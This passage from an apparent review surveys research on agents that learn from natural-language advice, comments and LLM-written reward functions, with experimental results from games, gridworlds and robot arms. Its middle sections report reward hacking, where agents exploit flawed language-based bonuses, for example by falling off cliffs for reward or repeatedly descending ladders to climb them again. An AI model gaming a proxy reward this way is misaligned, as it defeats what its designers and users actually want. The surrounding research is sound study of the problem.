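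The researchers divided 120 participants into three groups of 40, and each participant played five of the games. The first group played without help and then wrote advice for future players. Each person in the second group received the messages of one person from the first group. The third group received messages from the computer model, which had also played alone. Colas and colleagues give the number of lives per game as 15 in their methods and 10 in their results.

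The computer model's beliefs about a game take the form of short programs, called theories. A theory lists rules such as "yellow kills the player" or "the player wins when all the green squares are gone". The agent can run a theory as a game to see what would happen if it were true. It judges theories by Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

T is a theory, E is what happened in the agent's own play, and L is the message. P(T) is higher for theories with fewer rules. To calculate P(E | T), the agent replays its moves 20 times under the theory and counts how often the simulation produces the events it saw. To calculate P(L | T), the agent gives a language model (Llama 3.1) a description of the theory, asks it for advice to a future player, and calculates how likely the model would be to write exactly this message.

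The pragmatic listener in the mushroom task uses the same backwards reasoning, but here a language model replaces the fixed list of 39 utterances, so the agent can interpret free text. The agent also assumes a simpler speaker, one that describes the rules it believes without working out how the listener will act on them.

Suppose the agent assigns a 25% probability to yellow squares being deadly, and then reads "avoid yellow at all cost!" If the language model is 30 times as likely to write this under a theory in which yellow kills as under one in which it doesn't, the odds go from 1:3 to 10:1, and the probability rises to 91%. Only this ratio matters, so the language model doesn't need an accurate estimate of how often people write such a sentence. If the agent later touches a yellow square and survives, theories in which yellow always kills will lose nearly all their probability, because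 their simulations never produce that event.

The agent can't compare every theory, since even a game with five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ of them. It keeps 20 candidates and repeatedly changes one rule in each, always accepting changes that make the theory more probable and sometimes accepting ones that make it less probable. The message also guides this search, because the language model uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about the rules, and the agent averages these answers with its usual probabilities for proposing each rule. If the agent would normally propose "yellow kills the player" 5% of the time and the language model gives that answer a probability of 90%, the agent will propose it 47.5% of the time.

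The agent chooses its next goal based on how much each interaction would help it win, according to its best theory, and how much the 20 candidate theories' predictions of the outcome differ. An interaction is worth trying when the predictions differ because the agent will learn something from the result.

### How much one message helped

Even without advice, the model finished all ten games within ten lives, while the median participant finished nine. A standard deep reinforcement learning agent didn't complete any level in ten lives. When Colas and colleagues gave their planner the true rules, it solved most games in its first life. This suggests that the model mainly lacked knowledge of the rules, which a message can supply.

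With a message from another person, participants needed a median of 2.25 attempts instead of 4, and the model needed 1.25 instead of 2.5. The researchers also calculated a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many levels a player completed with how few lives they used. The table shows the gain in this score over playing without advice.

| Learner | Gain from a person's message | Gain from the model's message |
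|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Computer model | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All four gains were statistically significant. People learned about equally well from either kind of writer, and the difference could be due to chance, but the model clearly learned more from model-written messages.

When the model wrote advice based on recordings of people's play, other copies of it still learned more from that advice than from the people's own messages, so the difference wasn't due to people knowing less about the games. People had written things like "orange is like terminator" or "take time to look for safe patterns", which other people could use but which were harder for the model to interpret. The same language model also wrote and interpreted the model's advice, so its assumptions about the speaker were much more accurate than they could be when the speaker was a person.

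Most of the benefit seems to have come from using the language model to suggest rules. Model-written messages raised the score by 0.088 over no advice. Without the suggested rules, the score fell by 0.058, leaving a gain of 0.030, so using the messages only to judge theories provided about a third of the benefit.

Colas and colleagues also had a language model play the games directly, with and without people's advice. It did not learn significantly better with advice and solved the first level in only three of the ten games. The model dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

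### What the advice changed

In four of the games, people and models that received a warning about a danger died 37% to 67% less often. Other messages pointed players to useful actions. In *relational*, players who knew that they could create tools found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because the researchers didn't control what the messages contained. Writers who mentioned the dangers may also have given better advice in general.

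Advice helped most in games with obscure rules or several hazards. It did little for people in games that mainly required quick reactions, where they still needed practice. Messages that helped people also tended to help the model, which Colas and colleagues take as a sign that the two combine language and experience in similar ways. But the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.24), and a clear message would probably help any learner that can read it.

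About 11% of people's messages contained mistakes. In one game, a person and a model received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green blocks completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times on average. Like the mushroom agent that wrongly treated spots as bad, the model may then avoid the evidence that would correct its mistake. Once all 20 candidate theories include the rule that green is deadly, the model assigns no information value to touching a green block. Colas and colleagues conclude that models like theirs need a way to judge how reliable advice is.

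In another experiment, ten agents played each game in turn, each with only two lives, and each passed a message to the next. Later agents did better in every game except the two that the first agent had already mastered. But there were occasional setbacks in *plaqueAttack*, in which the player defends bases against attackers. Agents could survive in two ways, and a message that described only one could keep the next agents from trying the other.

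All this advice was about the game, including how to win it, so an agent could in principle use the same formula to infer a speaker's own goals by writing them into its theories as win conditions. However, these players could see when they had scored, won or died. An agent that misunderstood a person's preferences would have no such signal to correct it unless the person spoke again.

### When telling beats showing

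Teachers can often demonstrate a task instead of explaining it. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) compared the two methods in *Show or Tell?*, using a version of the collecting game from the previous section. Learners had ten rounds to work out which coloured shapes were valuable, and saw their total score after each round. Between rounds, a teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. Some teachers could see the shapes, colours and values, while others saw only the values. The highest possible final score was 186.

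| Teaching | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None, but the player sees the values | 168 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours too | 100 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours too | 98 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| None | 59 |

Chat was as useful as demonstration when the teacher could see the shapes and colours, but no better than having no teacher when they couldn't. A teacher who doesn't know which objects are pink circles can still demonstrate by steering the robot to the best corner, but in chat has to write something like "the first one was good", which describes one object in a level the learner will never see again.

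Sumers and colleagues also estimated from the final rounds how much each learner valued each feature. People who had watched demonstrations were better at learning that circles in general were good. People whose chat teachers could see the features learned more precisely that one kind, such as pink circles, was especially valuable. Many of those teachers mentioned the best objects immediately but pointed out only later, if ever, that triangles were worth nothing.

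*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) varied how many features determined an object's value, to find out when language does better. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each was worth +1 or −1. In the simplest version, one feature determined the value. In the middle version, two features determined it together, so solid pink and hollow blue shapes might be worth +1 and the rest −1. In the hardest version, all three features mattered. After ten rounds, learners stated the value of each of the eight kinds of object.

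Among the 208 pairs who finished, those who used language taught the values more accurately, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complicated. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on rules that were too simple, although the evidence for this was weak (p = .045).

In a second experiment with 284 pairs, the researchers hid the features from some of the teachers. This made teaching by language much less effective but had little effect on demonstrations. Most learners could still work out the simplest rule from a chat teacher who couldn't see the features, but they scored fewer points while learning than those who watched demonstrations, which suggests that they learned the rule more slowly.

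*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern with simulated teachers and learners. Demonstrations worked better for easy tasks and language for harder ones. Language was also more robust when the teacher wasn't very competent.

These studies are closer to reward recovery than the video game experiments, because the learner had to find out what the objects were worth. But the experimenters set those values as facts about the game, rather than using the teachers' own preferences, and learners could check them against their scores. The results with hidden features are a warning for anyone who wants to talk to an agent, because a program that processes camera images may not distinguish the things its user has words for.

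### Instructions as bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge

The learners described so far used language to form beliefs about a game. Other researchers have turned language into extra rewards, often for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs through rooms full of traps. The game gives its first reward only after a long series of correct moves. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard agent still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames.

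In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) had crowd workers watch three-second clips of people playing the game and write instructions that would produce the same play. The workers wrote 6,870 descriptions, such as "climb down the ladder", though some were misspelled or just said "wait". The researchers then trained a neural network, LEARN, to predict whether a description matched how often the player had pressed each of 18 action buttons.

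During reinforcement learning, the agent has one instruction for the task. After every step, LEARN estimates the probability that the actions so far match the instruction and the probability that they don't. The potential is the first probability minus the second. The agent's bonus is the change in potential, calculated in a way that doesn't alter which policy is best. For example, if the probability of a match rises from 60% to 80%, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the agent gains about 0.4.

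Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks in which the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a particular place, and collected three instructions for each task. In 500,000 steps, agents with the language bonus completed the task 1,529 times on average, and agents without it 903 times. That is 69% more, although the paper reports 60%. Agents with the bonus reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps, 28% fewer than agents without it. They learned significantly faster in 11 of the 15 tasks and significantly slower in one.

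The bonus worked partly by discouraging useless actions. When the instruction was "climb down the ladder", pressing down had almost no correlation with the potential, but every other common action had a strong negative correlation. In the task that went worse, two of the three instructions included the word "jump", which LEARN had not learned to match reliably with the right buttons.

LEARN does not use the screen or the order of the actions, so an agent can earn the bonus for "climb down the ladder" by pressing down where there is no ladder. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended the method, and its agents completed the same 15 tasks more often than LEARN's did. In both studies, the researchers had already written the goal into the reward and the instructions described how to reach it, so the agents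 did not have to learn anybody's preferences.

### Bonuses for behaviour that only resembles the text

Later systems compare the instruction with what happens on screen. A vision-language model, trained on images or videos together with text, converts the agent's behaviour and the instruction into vectors (lists of numbers). The agent gets a larger bonus the more closely the two vectors align, as measured by their cosine similarity.

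Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that such bonuses often reward the wrong behaviour. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words and can get similar scores, although they lead to very different outcomes. The similarity score can also be high when the agent has done only part of the task or done it in the wrong order. To test this, the researchers took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and altered them so that they no longer matched, for instance by adding "do not" to the instruction or reversing the recording. The models still gave many of the altered pairs high scores.

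The agents learned to exploit these mistakes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, some received rewards for falling off cliffs when they were supposed to fetch a key. Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of language bonus in this game, in *Minigrid*, which involves long sequences of instructions, and in *Crafter*, a two-dimensional survival game. For comparison, they trained agents with no bonus and agents with a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

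| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language bonus (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language bonus (ELLM-) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with the remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with the remedy and curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Agents given either language bonus did worse than agents given no bonus in every game, though only slightly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The instructions came from experts and were correct, so the problem was in converting them to rewards.

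False positives (rewards for the wrong behaviour) seem to do more damage than false negatives (missing rewards for the right behaviour). A missing bonus deprives the agent of some guidance, but a misplaced one gives it a reason to return to the wrong place, such as the bottom of a cliff. Huang and colleagues tested this by starting with a perfect bonus and either removing some rewards or adding small ones in the wrong places. The added rewards hurt performance more. The test may exaggerate the difference, because they added false rewards to a percentage of the whole map but removed rewards from a percentage of only the places that deserved one.

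Their remedy, BiMI, makes the bonus harder to earn. The agent receives it only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold based on examples of correct behaviour. The method also reduces the bonus for instructions that the model recognises too often:

bonus = max(1 − p, 0) if the similarity is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here p is the share of steps in the previous training round in which the model classified the agent as fulfilling the instruction. If it detected "climbing the ladder" in 40% of those steps, the bonus would fall from 1 to 0.6.

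Huang and colleagues report that BiMI improved Pixl2R by an average of 67% relative to the faulty bonus. Compared with no bonus, it clearly helped in *Minigrid*, made little difference in *Montezuma's Revenge* and still left the agent performing much worse in *Crafter*. Combined with curiosity, it did much better than curiosity alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in *Minigrid* and much worse in *Crafter*. BiMI can therefore make a language bonus useful, but adding one can still hurt performance in some games.

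The problem remains in more recent work. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an assembly task in which a pre-trained vision-language model supplied all the rewards. The agent collected more and more reward during training but never completed the task. In the games above, a real reward for success could help correct the agent, but this agent had only the mistaken reward to learn from. The same would be true of an agent whose only information about a person's preferences came through such a model.

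Even a rule that the agent interprets correctly can create a false incentive. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the advice "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" in the game *Kangaroo*, which the agent could learn to play almost perfectly without advice. The researchers raised the estimated value of going up whenever the agent was on a ladder. The agent began climbing down ladders so that it could climb up again, much like the bicycle that circled its starting point, and its learning deteriorated significantly.

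Advice worked better in a block-stacking task from the same study, where the agent asked an expert for help when it was uncertain what to do. It earned higher rewards and learned more steadily than an agent without advice. Asking only when uncertain should reduce the risk of disrupting what the agent already does well. In both tasks, the advice consisted of formal rules about how to act, so the agent didn't have to interpret free text.

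### Comments on the last move and hints about the next

In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) studied what kind of language helps most. They distinguished hindsight ("You are getting too close to the enemy") from foresight ("You should go left to avoid the enemy on the right"). Their agents learned from recorded attempts at tasks in four simulated environments, including household chores and a robot arm. A program compared each recorded move with what an expert agent would have done and added comments from fixed templates. For some agents, GPT-4 had reworded the templates in many ways.

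| Language during training | Average performance |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Hindsight and foresight, fixed wording | 47.8% |
| Hindsight and foresight, varied wording | 58.0% |

Varying the wording helped about as much as introducing language did. This makes sense because GPT-4 also sent the agents freely worded comments during the test, and agents that had seen only one wording may have struggled to understand them.

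The comments during the test also make it hard to tell how much the agents had learned. GPT-4 had access to the expert's next action and could include it in the comments. When Xi and colleagues turned the comments off, agents trained with varied language performed about as well as agents trained without language, or better in some environments. Much of the 20-point advantage therefore seems to come from following hints during the test. Agents also did better the more often they received comments, as one would expect if they relied on hints. But even with deliberately misleading comments, they performed about as well as the agents trained without language.

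The researchers also gave agents a new task and 5, 10 or 20 recorded attempts to learn it from. Agents that had trained on both hindsight and foresight did about as well with 5 or 10 attempts as the others did with 20. This comparison may overstate the gain in sample efficiency, because the new attempts also came with comments, and an agent that had trained without language had to learn what the comments meant as well as how to do the task.

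Language improved the agents' efficiency most on tasks of moderate difficulty and did little on very easy or very hard ones. An agent can solve an easy task without help, and it may fail a very hard one even with good hints. The comments were about progress towards goals set by the simulators, so Xi and colleagues did not test whether the agents could learn a preference. They also did not use human speakers, because collecting live comments would have been expensive and hard to scale.

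## Experiments in which a language model interprets people's comments

Before large language models, a program that learned from free text needed a lot of preparation. For the collecting game, Sumers and colleagues wrote lists of synonyms and trained a classifier on hundreds of labelled messages. Lin and colleagues trained networks on people's flight requests. A large language model can do most of this work without further training. Researchers describe the task in a prompt, add a few examples, and have the model turn each comment into training data for a reward model.

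The language model only has to identify which situations a comment refers to and whether the comment describes them as good or bad, so it doesn't need advance information about what the person wants. But the reward model learns from this output, so any mistake in it becomes an error in the agent's goal.

### From a comment to a reward model

Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026), in *From Words To Rewards*, built a system that repeats five steps:

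1. The agent follows its current policy while a person watches.
2. The person writes a comment.
3. A language model (GPT-4o) receives the comment, the states the agent passed through, and the names and positions of any landmarks. It outputs a list of states, each with the label "good" or "bad".
4. The reward model learns from the new labels.
5. The agent finds the best policy under the updated reward model.

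Before assigning labels, the language model has to classify the comment, because "To the left of the lamp is good" could praise a step the agent took or recommend one it hasn't tried. The labels can be positive for the start of an attempt and negative for the end, whereas the 2021 sentiment method spread praise over everything the learner had just collected.

### Twenty-six people in a gridworld

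The main experiment took place in a simulated house, a 5-by-10 grid with four household objects. The agent takes ten steps, each to the right or up, and should follow a grey path that only the participant can see. Each cell on the path is worth 1 and every other cell is worth 0.

The agent keeps an estimate of the value of every cell, starting at 0.5. One "good" label raises the estimate to 0.75, and one "bad" label lowers it to 0.25. A cell with one label of each kind returns to 0.5, so a later comment can cancel a misreading. If a participant writes "Go above the clock", the language model labels the cell above the clock as good, even if the agent has never been there. The agent then calculates the route with the highest total value and tries it.

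The 26 participants, mostly university students, gave four rounds of feedback in each room. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues randomly assigned each of them to two of four kinds of feedback. Two kinds were written comments, one with guidance on phrasing and one without. The other two were preference comparisons between two routes and short verdicts on the whole route, such as "it is horrible", which a sentiment analyser converted into a score. The researchers also simulated agents that received the true reward, either for each cell they visited or as a total for the route.

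| Feedback | Perfect routes after four rounds |
|---|---|
| Comments, with guidance | 25.5% |
| True reward for each cell visited | 25.0% |
| Comments, without guidance | 0% |
| Preference comparisons | 0% |
| Sentiment of a verdict on the route | 0% |
| True total for the route | 0% |

The 25.5% is 13 of 51 runs. Requiring a perfect route makes the differences look larger than they are, because one wrong cell counts as failure. On the average number of wrong steps, which is more informative, guided comments were still significantly better than comparisons (p = .002), but unguided comments and comparisons did about equally well.

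The language model correctly labeled whether a cell was on the grey path 70.6% of the time with guidance and 63.7% of the time with comparisons. Comparisons produce many wrong labels because the system gives credit to every cell that is in the preferred route but not in the other one. If six cells are only in the preferred route and four of them are on the grey path, the other two get credit as well.

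The sentiment condition is a weak version of the 2021 method because participants gave only an overall verdict, while teachers in the collecting game could also describe what was valuable. The result therefore shows that one score for a whole route isn't enough, which is also why the true total did badly.

### Why comments could match the true reward

The comments worked about as well as the true reward, even though three in ten of their labels were wrong. After the first round, guided comments had reduced the error more than the true reward had. After four rounds the true reward was slightly ahead, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

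This is because the true-reward agent learned only about the cells it visited. If it left the grey path at the third step, it learned which of the later cells it visited were wrong, but not where the path continued. A participant could see the whole path and tell the agent where to go next. In the combination lock analogy, the true reward is like a display that shows which digits of an attempt are right, while a comment can also reveal some of the correct digits.

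An agent with the complete reward function would have needed no feedback, because it could have calculated the perfect route immediately. The experiment therefore compares a teacher who knows the answer with a marker who only grades attempts. It fairly demonstrates why comments help, but it doesn't show that they are as good as knowing the true reward.

The experiment tests learning speed and reward recovery together, because the agent could do well only by inferring the target from what participants wrote. But the recovery is narrow, since the reward model is a list of values for the cells of one room and the agent can't apply what it learned to another room. Participants could also see the target, as in the studies with assigned rewards.

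### How guidance changed the comments

Participants without guidance often wrote comments that the language model couldn't interpret. One told the agent to follow the grey path until it reached the star, but neither the path nor the star was in the prompt. Others told it to return to its first attempt, although the prompt contained only the latest one.

Participants given guidance were asked to treat each route separately and to avoid mentioning the grey path or the star or giving directions such as "turn right later". They were advised to say which steps or places were good or bad and to identify places by the furniture. In the room where the earlier participant had mentioned the star, a participant with guidance wrote that the first two steps were correct and added, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet."

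This advice made comments more useful without changing their average length of about 17 words. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that it raised label accuracy by 19.1%. If they mean percentage points, only about half of the labels from unguided comments were correct. Guided participants were also the only group to give more positive than negative information. Positive information is more useful here because each step has only a few right cells and many wrong ones.

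To find out how ambiguous the comments were, the researchers gave them to five language models and compared the labels. At least three models agreed on 48.5% of the labels from unguided comments and 73.3% of those from guided ones. Labels that all five models produced were correct 84% of the time, compared with 43% for labels that only one model produced. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest discarding labels on which the models disagree, but they did not test whether agents would learn better as a result.

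Participants' comments on the same rooms also led to very different labels. On average, two guided participants had 22% of their labels in common, compared with 10% without guidance. Some of this variation is harmless, because two people can comment correctly on different cells.

Better language models helped, but they didn't remove the need for guidance. The researchers tested seven models on the collected comments. With guided comments, the share of perfect routes ranged from 9.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 31.4% for Sonar Reasoning, a model from Perplexity. With unguided comments, no model exceeded 8.8%. Newer models would probably misinterpret fewer comments, but even a model that interpreted every comment correctly couldn't find a path that isn't in its prompt.

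Some of the guidance to participants compensated for design choices that limited which comments the system could use. If the prompt had included earlier routes, participants could have referred to them, and a system that also learned rewards for actions could have used comments such as "turn right later". An agent for everyday use would need to handle more kinds of comments, because its users are unlikely to study a list of rules before giving feedback.

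### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

In a house with 50 cells, an agent can keep a separate estimate for each cell. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tried two tasks with far too many states for this, so they trained a neural network to predict the reward from the labelled examples.

In the first task, a simulated arm with two joints had to keep its fingertip close to a target. The language model received the arm's positions but no information about the target. The evaluator watched a video with frame numbers and coloured circles, and could write comments such as "The movement from frame 4 to 8 is wrong." The language model matched the frame numbers to positions of the arm, so the evaluator didn't need to know about joint angles.

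Ten comments raised the agent's reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, the agent at first kept repeating a movement with the arm fully bent. The predicted reward was high only in a small area around the target after ten comments, but in large parts of the space after ten comparisons. This is direct evidence of reward recovery, though an agent trained on the true reward still performed better.

The second task was to turn a Rubik's cube until the front face showed an orange X. The agent succeeded after ten comments, while ten comparisons brought no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the X's five squares orange.

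The appendix makes these results less impressive. One of the paper's authors, who knew how the system worked, gave the feedback in both tasks, and the arm experiment had three runs for each method. In the cube task, all ten comments also stated the goal, and most specified five orange squares in the shape of an X. The language model therefore had to turn an explicit description into labelled examples rather than infer the goal from criticism.

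Training with the true reward also worked badly on the cube, for a reason unrelated to language. The reward gave 2 points for each correct square, averaged over the ten steps of an attempt. An agent with three correct squares may have to disturb them to place the other two, and it loses points while it does so. The complete X still had the highest reward, but the learning algorithm didn't find it, even after the researchers adjusted its learning rate. The comments seem to have provided a reward that was easier to learn from.

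In a second cube task, making an Italian flag, the agent with five comments earned 6.67 of a possible 7.88 points. The researchers suggest the result already looked good enough to the evaluator. An agent that learns from comments can stop improving once the person has nothing left to criticise, even if they would have preferred something better.

### Comments that compare

Many comments on behaviour describe what should change rather than what is good. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) studied comments such as "move faster" or "move farther from the stove" in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*. These comments are easy to give but incomplete, because they indicate a direction but not how far to go or how much the change matters.

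Their method first learns what such phrases mean. The training data consists of pairs of robot movements, A and B, with a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't say which movement is better. One network turns each movement into a vector φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ. Training adjusts both so that the sentence points from A to B:

P(sentence fits the change from A to B) = σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

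The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. Once the vectors for movements and comments share a space, the system can add them. If the robot shows a movement with vector φ and the person makes a comment with vector ψ, then φ + ψ represents an imaginary movement that includes the suggested improvement.

Suppose the vectors have two entries, for speed and for distance from the stove. The robot shows (0.5, 0.1), and the person says "move farther from the stove", which corresponds to (0, 1). The imaginary movement is then (0.5, 1.1), and the reward model learns two things from the comment:

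- The person prefers (0.5, 1.1) to the movement they saw, so distance from the stove is good.
- The person probably also prefers (0.5, 1.1) to the result of other comments they could have made. "Move faster" would have led to (1.5, 0.1), so distance probably matters more than speed.

The second inference uses the same reasoning as the pragmatic listener in the mushroom task. It can also go wrong, since someone who cares most about speed may mention the stove because the robot is already fast enough. What a person comments on depends on both how much each feature matters to them and how much it could improve, and one comment isn't enough to separate the two.

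Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot arms, one lifting a cube and the other pushing a button. On new movements and sentences, the vectors matched the direction of the change 84.9% and 82.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Simulated people with known reward functions then gave either comments or preference comparisons. The reward model learned faster from comments than from comparisons, and learned best when it used both inferences.

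But the simulated people were unusually helpful. They tended to mention the feature with the largest product of weight and remaining gap, so their choice of comment was a good clue to what would improve the reward most. Their sentences also came from the same collection of phrases about a few known features.

### People and a real robot

Yang and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave 20 comments in one session and 20 comparisons in another, and half the people started with comments. After every five responses, the robot showed the movement that the learned reward function rated highest, and the person scored it from 1 to 5.

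Over the whole session, these scores were significantly higher with comments than with comparisons. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the comment method 23.9% higher on average for qualities such as how quickly the robot adapted and how much they trusted it. They also needed 11.3% less time per response, even though they had to type, because they watched one movement instead of two. The gridworld study counted only rounds of feedback, so this result is better evidence that comments can save people's time. However, only six of the ten participants found comments convenient, while eight found comparisons convenient.

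These people had no assigned reward function, so the researchers couldn't check directly what the robot had learned about their preferences. The scores show that people liked the movement it chose. But the robot chose from only 32 recorded movements, and it can pick a good one from so few even if its reward function is wrong about many others. The researchers had also told participants to want the spoon and avoid the pan, leaving mainly the speed to personal taste.

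In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues let people correct a single movement with up to ten comments, without learning a reward function. People were generally positive about this approach, but in simulations it did not reach the best movement. Each correction was made without using the earlier ones, so the robot could alternate between good movements. A reward function avoids this by combining all the comments so far.

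### Choosing which behaviour to show

The robot in this study showed movements at random, including ones that gave people little to say. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, added a way to choose them. The robot picks the movement Q whose comment l should tell it most about the reward function w:

information gain = H(l | Q) − average of H(l | Q, w)

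H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the person's reward function, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. A movement is good if different people would comment on it differently, but each person would know what to say.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to a person caring only about speed and caring only about distance from the stove. If it moves slowly and close to the stove, the first kind of person will say "faster" and the second "farther away". The comment reveals which kind of person is speaking, so it provides 1 bit of information. If the robot moves quickly and close to the stove, the second kind of person will still say "farther away", but the first has nothing to correct. If the first kind picks one of the two comments at random, the information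 gain is only 0.31 bits.

In simulations, choosing movements this way led to faster learning than showing them at random. As the number of preference comparisons in these simulations grew, the reward model got better at predicting which of two movements a simulated person would prefer, but the movement it rated highest got worse.

The improvement for real users was small. Another study with ten people found survey scores 8.31% higher than with random movements, but the difference in how people rated the robot's chosen movement was not statistically significant. With only 32 movements available, a random selection would probably have included many of the useful ones.

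### When a comment leaves out the object

People don't always name the thing to avoid, as in "Move farther from the stove". *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to bring a mug and says only "Stay away". The words don't specify whether the robot should avoid the table, the laptop or the human. The demonstration alone is also ambiguous, because a curved route past the laptop might reflect a wish either to avoid the laptop or to stay near the human.

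They address this by having a language model interpret the instruction and the demonstration together. The model receives the instruction, the demonstrated route and the shortest route between the same two points. If the demonstration differs from the shortest route mainly by keeping clear of the laptop, the model rewrites the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop." If several explanations fit, it returns all of them, and each becomes a training example. This avoids committing to one guess, but it can put wrong instructions into the training data.

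A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. For the laptop instruction, these would be the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. During training, the system randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalises the reward model if its prediction changes. This serves the same purpose as the feature swaps of Peng and colleagues.

Hwang and colleagues use a penalty because deleting the numbers marked irrelevant would make mistakes harder to correct. If the language model wrongly marked the laptop as irrelevant and the system deleted its position, the reward model could never learn to avoid the laptop. With a penalty, enough demonstrations can still outweigh the mistake. The best results they report are 15% better performance than earlier methods that combine demonstrations and language, and 4.7 times less data.

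### Reward functions written as code

People can also describe what they want before the agent starts and have a language model write the reward function as a program. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, and Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, established this approach in 2023 and 2024. Eureka gives the model a description of the task and parts of the simulator's code. The model writes several reward functions, an agent trains on each, and the model revises the reward code based on the results.

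To decide which version is better, Eureka needs a separate measure of success, called a fitness function. That works if the goal is to make a simulated robot run fast, because a program can measure speed. It is less useful for personal preferences. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that such measures rarely exist in practice, and that people often find it easier to criticise a result than to describe a goal precisely. (Their own cube experiment did rely on a precise description of the goal.)

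Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, looked at a different limitation, which is that most of these programs write a "flat" reward function, r(s, a), that depends only on the current state and action. Some wishes also depend on what happened earlier. For example, someone may want a rescue robot to deliver all the food before it starts on the medical supplies. If the robot's state doesn't record what it has delivered, a flat reward function can't determine which item should come next.

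Their method, L2HR, divides the task into subtasks such as "pick up food" and has GPT-4o write two reward functions:

- r_H(o⁻, s, o) scores the choice of subtask o in state s, given that the previous subtask was o⁻.
- r_L(s, o, a) scores each action a while the agent is working on subtask o.

The first can give a bonus for fetching food after delivering food. The second can express wishes about how to do one subtask, such as avoiding a stool only while carrying eggs. Qian and colleagues prove that this form can express everything a flat reward function can and more. The proof depends on what the state contains, because a flat reward function could also handle the order if the designer added the previous subtask to the state. The two-level form provides this memory automatically, so it could also express the wish of the forager who never wants the same kind of mushroom twice in a row.

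### Testing the two-level rewards

Qian and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Rescue World, the robot should deliver all supplies of one type before switching to the other, and avoid dangerous areas while carrying something. In iTHOR, a household simulator, it should alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. In Kitchen, it should chop the ingredients of a salad in a particular order.

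GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate reward functions of each form for each task. The researchers discarded code that didn't run and agents that failed to complete the basic task. They also trained agents on expert-written reward functions, to separate the limits of each form from the language model's mistakes. The table shows how many of the remaining agents fully followed the wishes.

| | Flat, by GPT-4o | Two-level, by GPT-4o | Flat, by experts | Two-level, by experts |
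|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 12.5% | 69.2% | 0% | 80% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Kitchen | 10.0% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% |

In Rescue World and iTHOR, even experts couldn't write a flat reward function that worked, so a better language model wouldn't have solved the problem. The 12.5% in Rescue World came from agents that happened to deliver the supplies in the right order. In Kitchen, a flat reward function can express the wish, and the experts' version worked every time. GPT-4o usually failed to write one because it had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion. With two levels, the code could refer to the subtask "chop onion" instead.

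GPT-4o also misread some wishes when it wrote flat rewards. It should have penalised the robot for being near the stool on its way to an egg, but the code applied the penalty only when the robot picked something up or put it down. In other cases, the code referred to variables that didn't exist, such as the type of the last delivery, or guessed that type from the robot's location.

Thirty people then watched videos from Rescue World and Kitchen and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the written wishes. For delivering one type at a time, the two-level agents averaged 4.76 and the flat agents 2.42. For the chopping order, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The two kinds of agent received similar ratings for avoiding dangerous areas, a wish that a flat reward function can also express.

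These results are good evidence that an agent can recover more of a stated wish if its reward function has a suitable form. They don't show how well the method handles ordinary people's language. The researchers wrote the wishes themselves and, for the two-level method, had already separated those about the order of subtasks from those about how to do each one. The raters judged the agents against these texts, not their own preferences. The researchers also didn't test whether language made learning faster.

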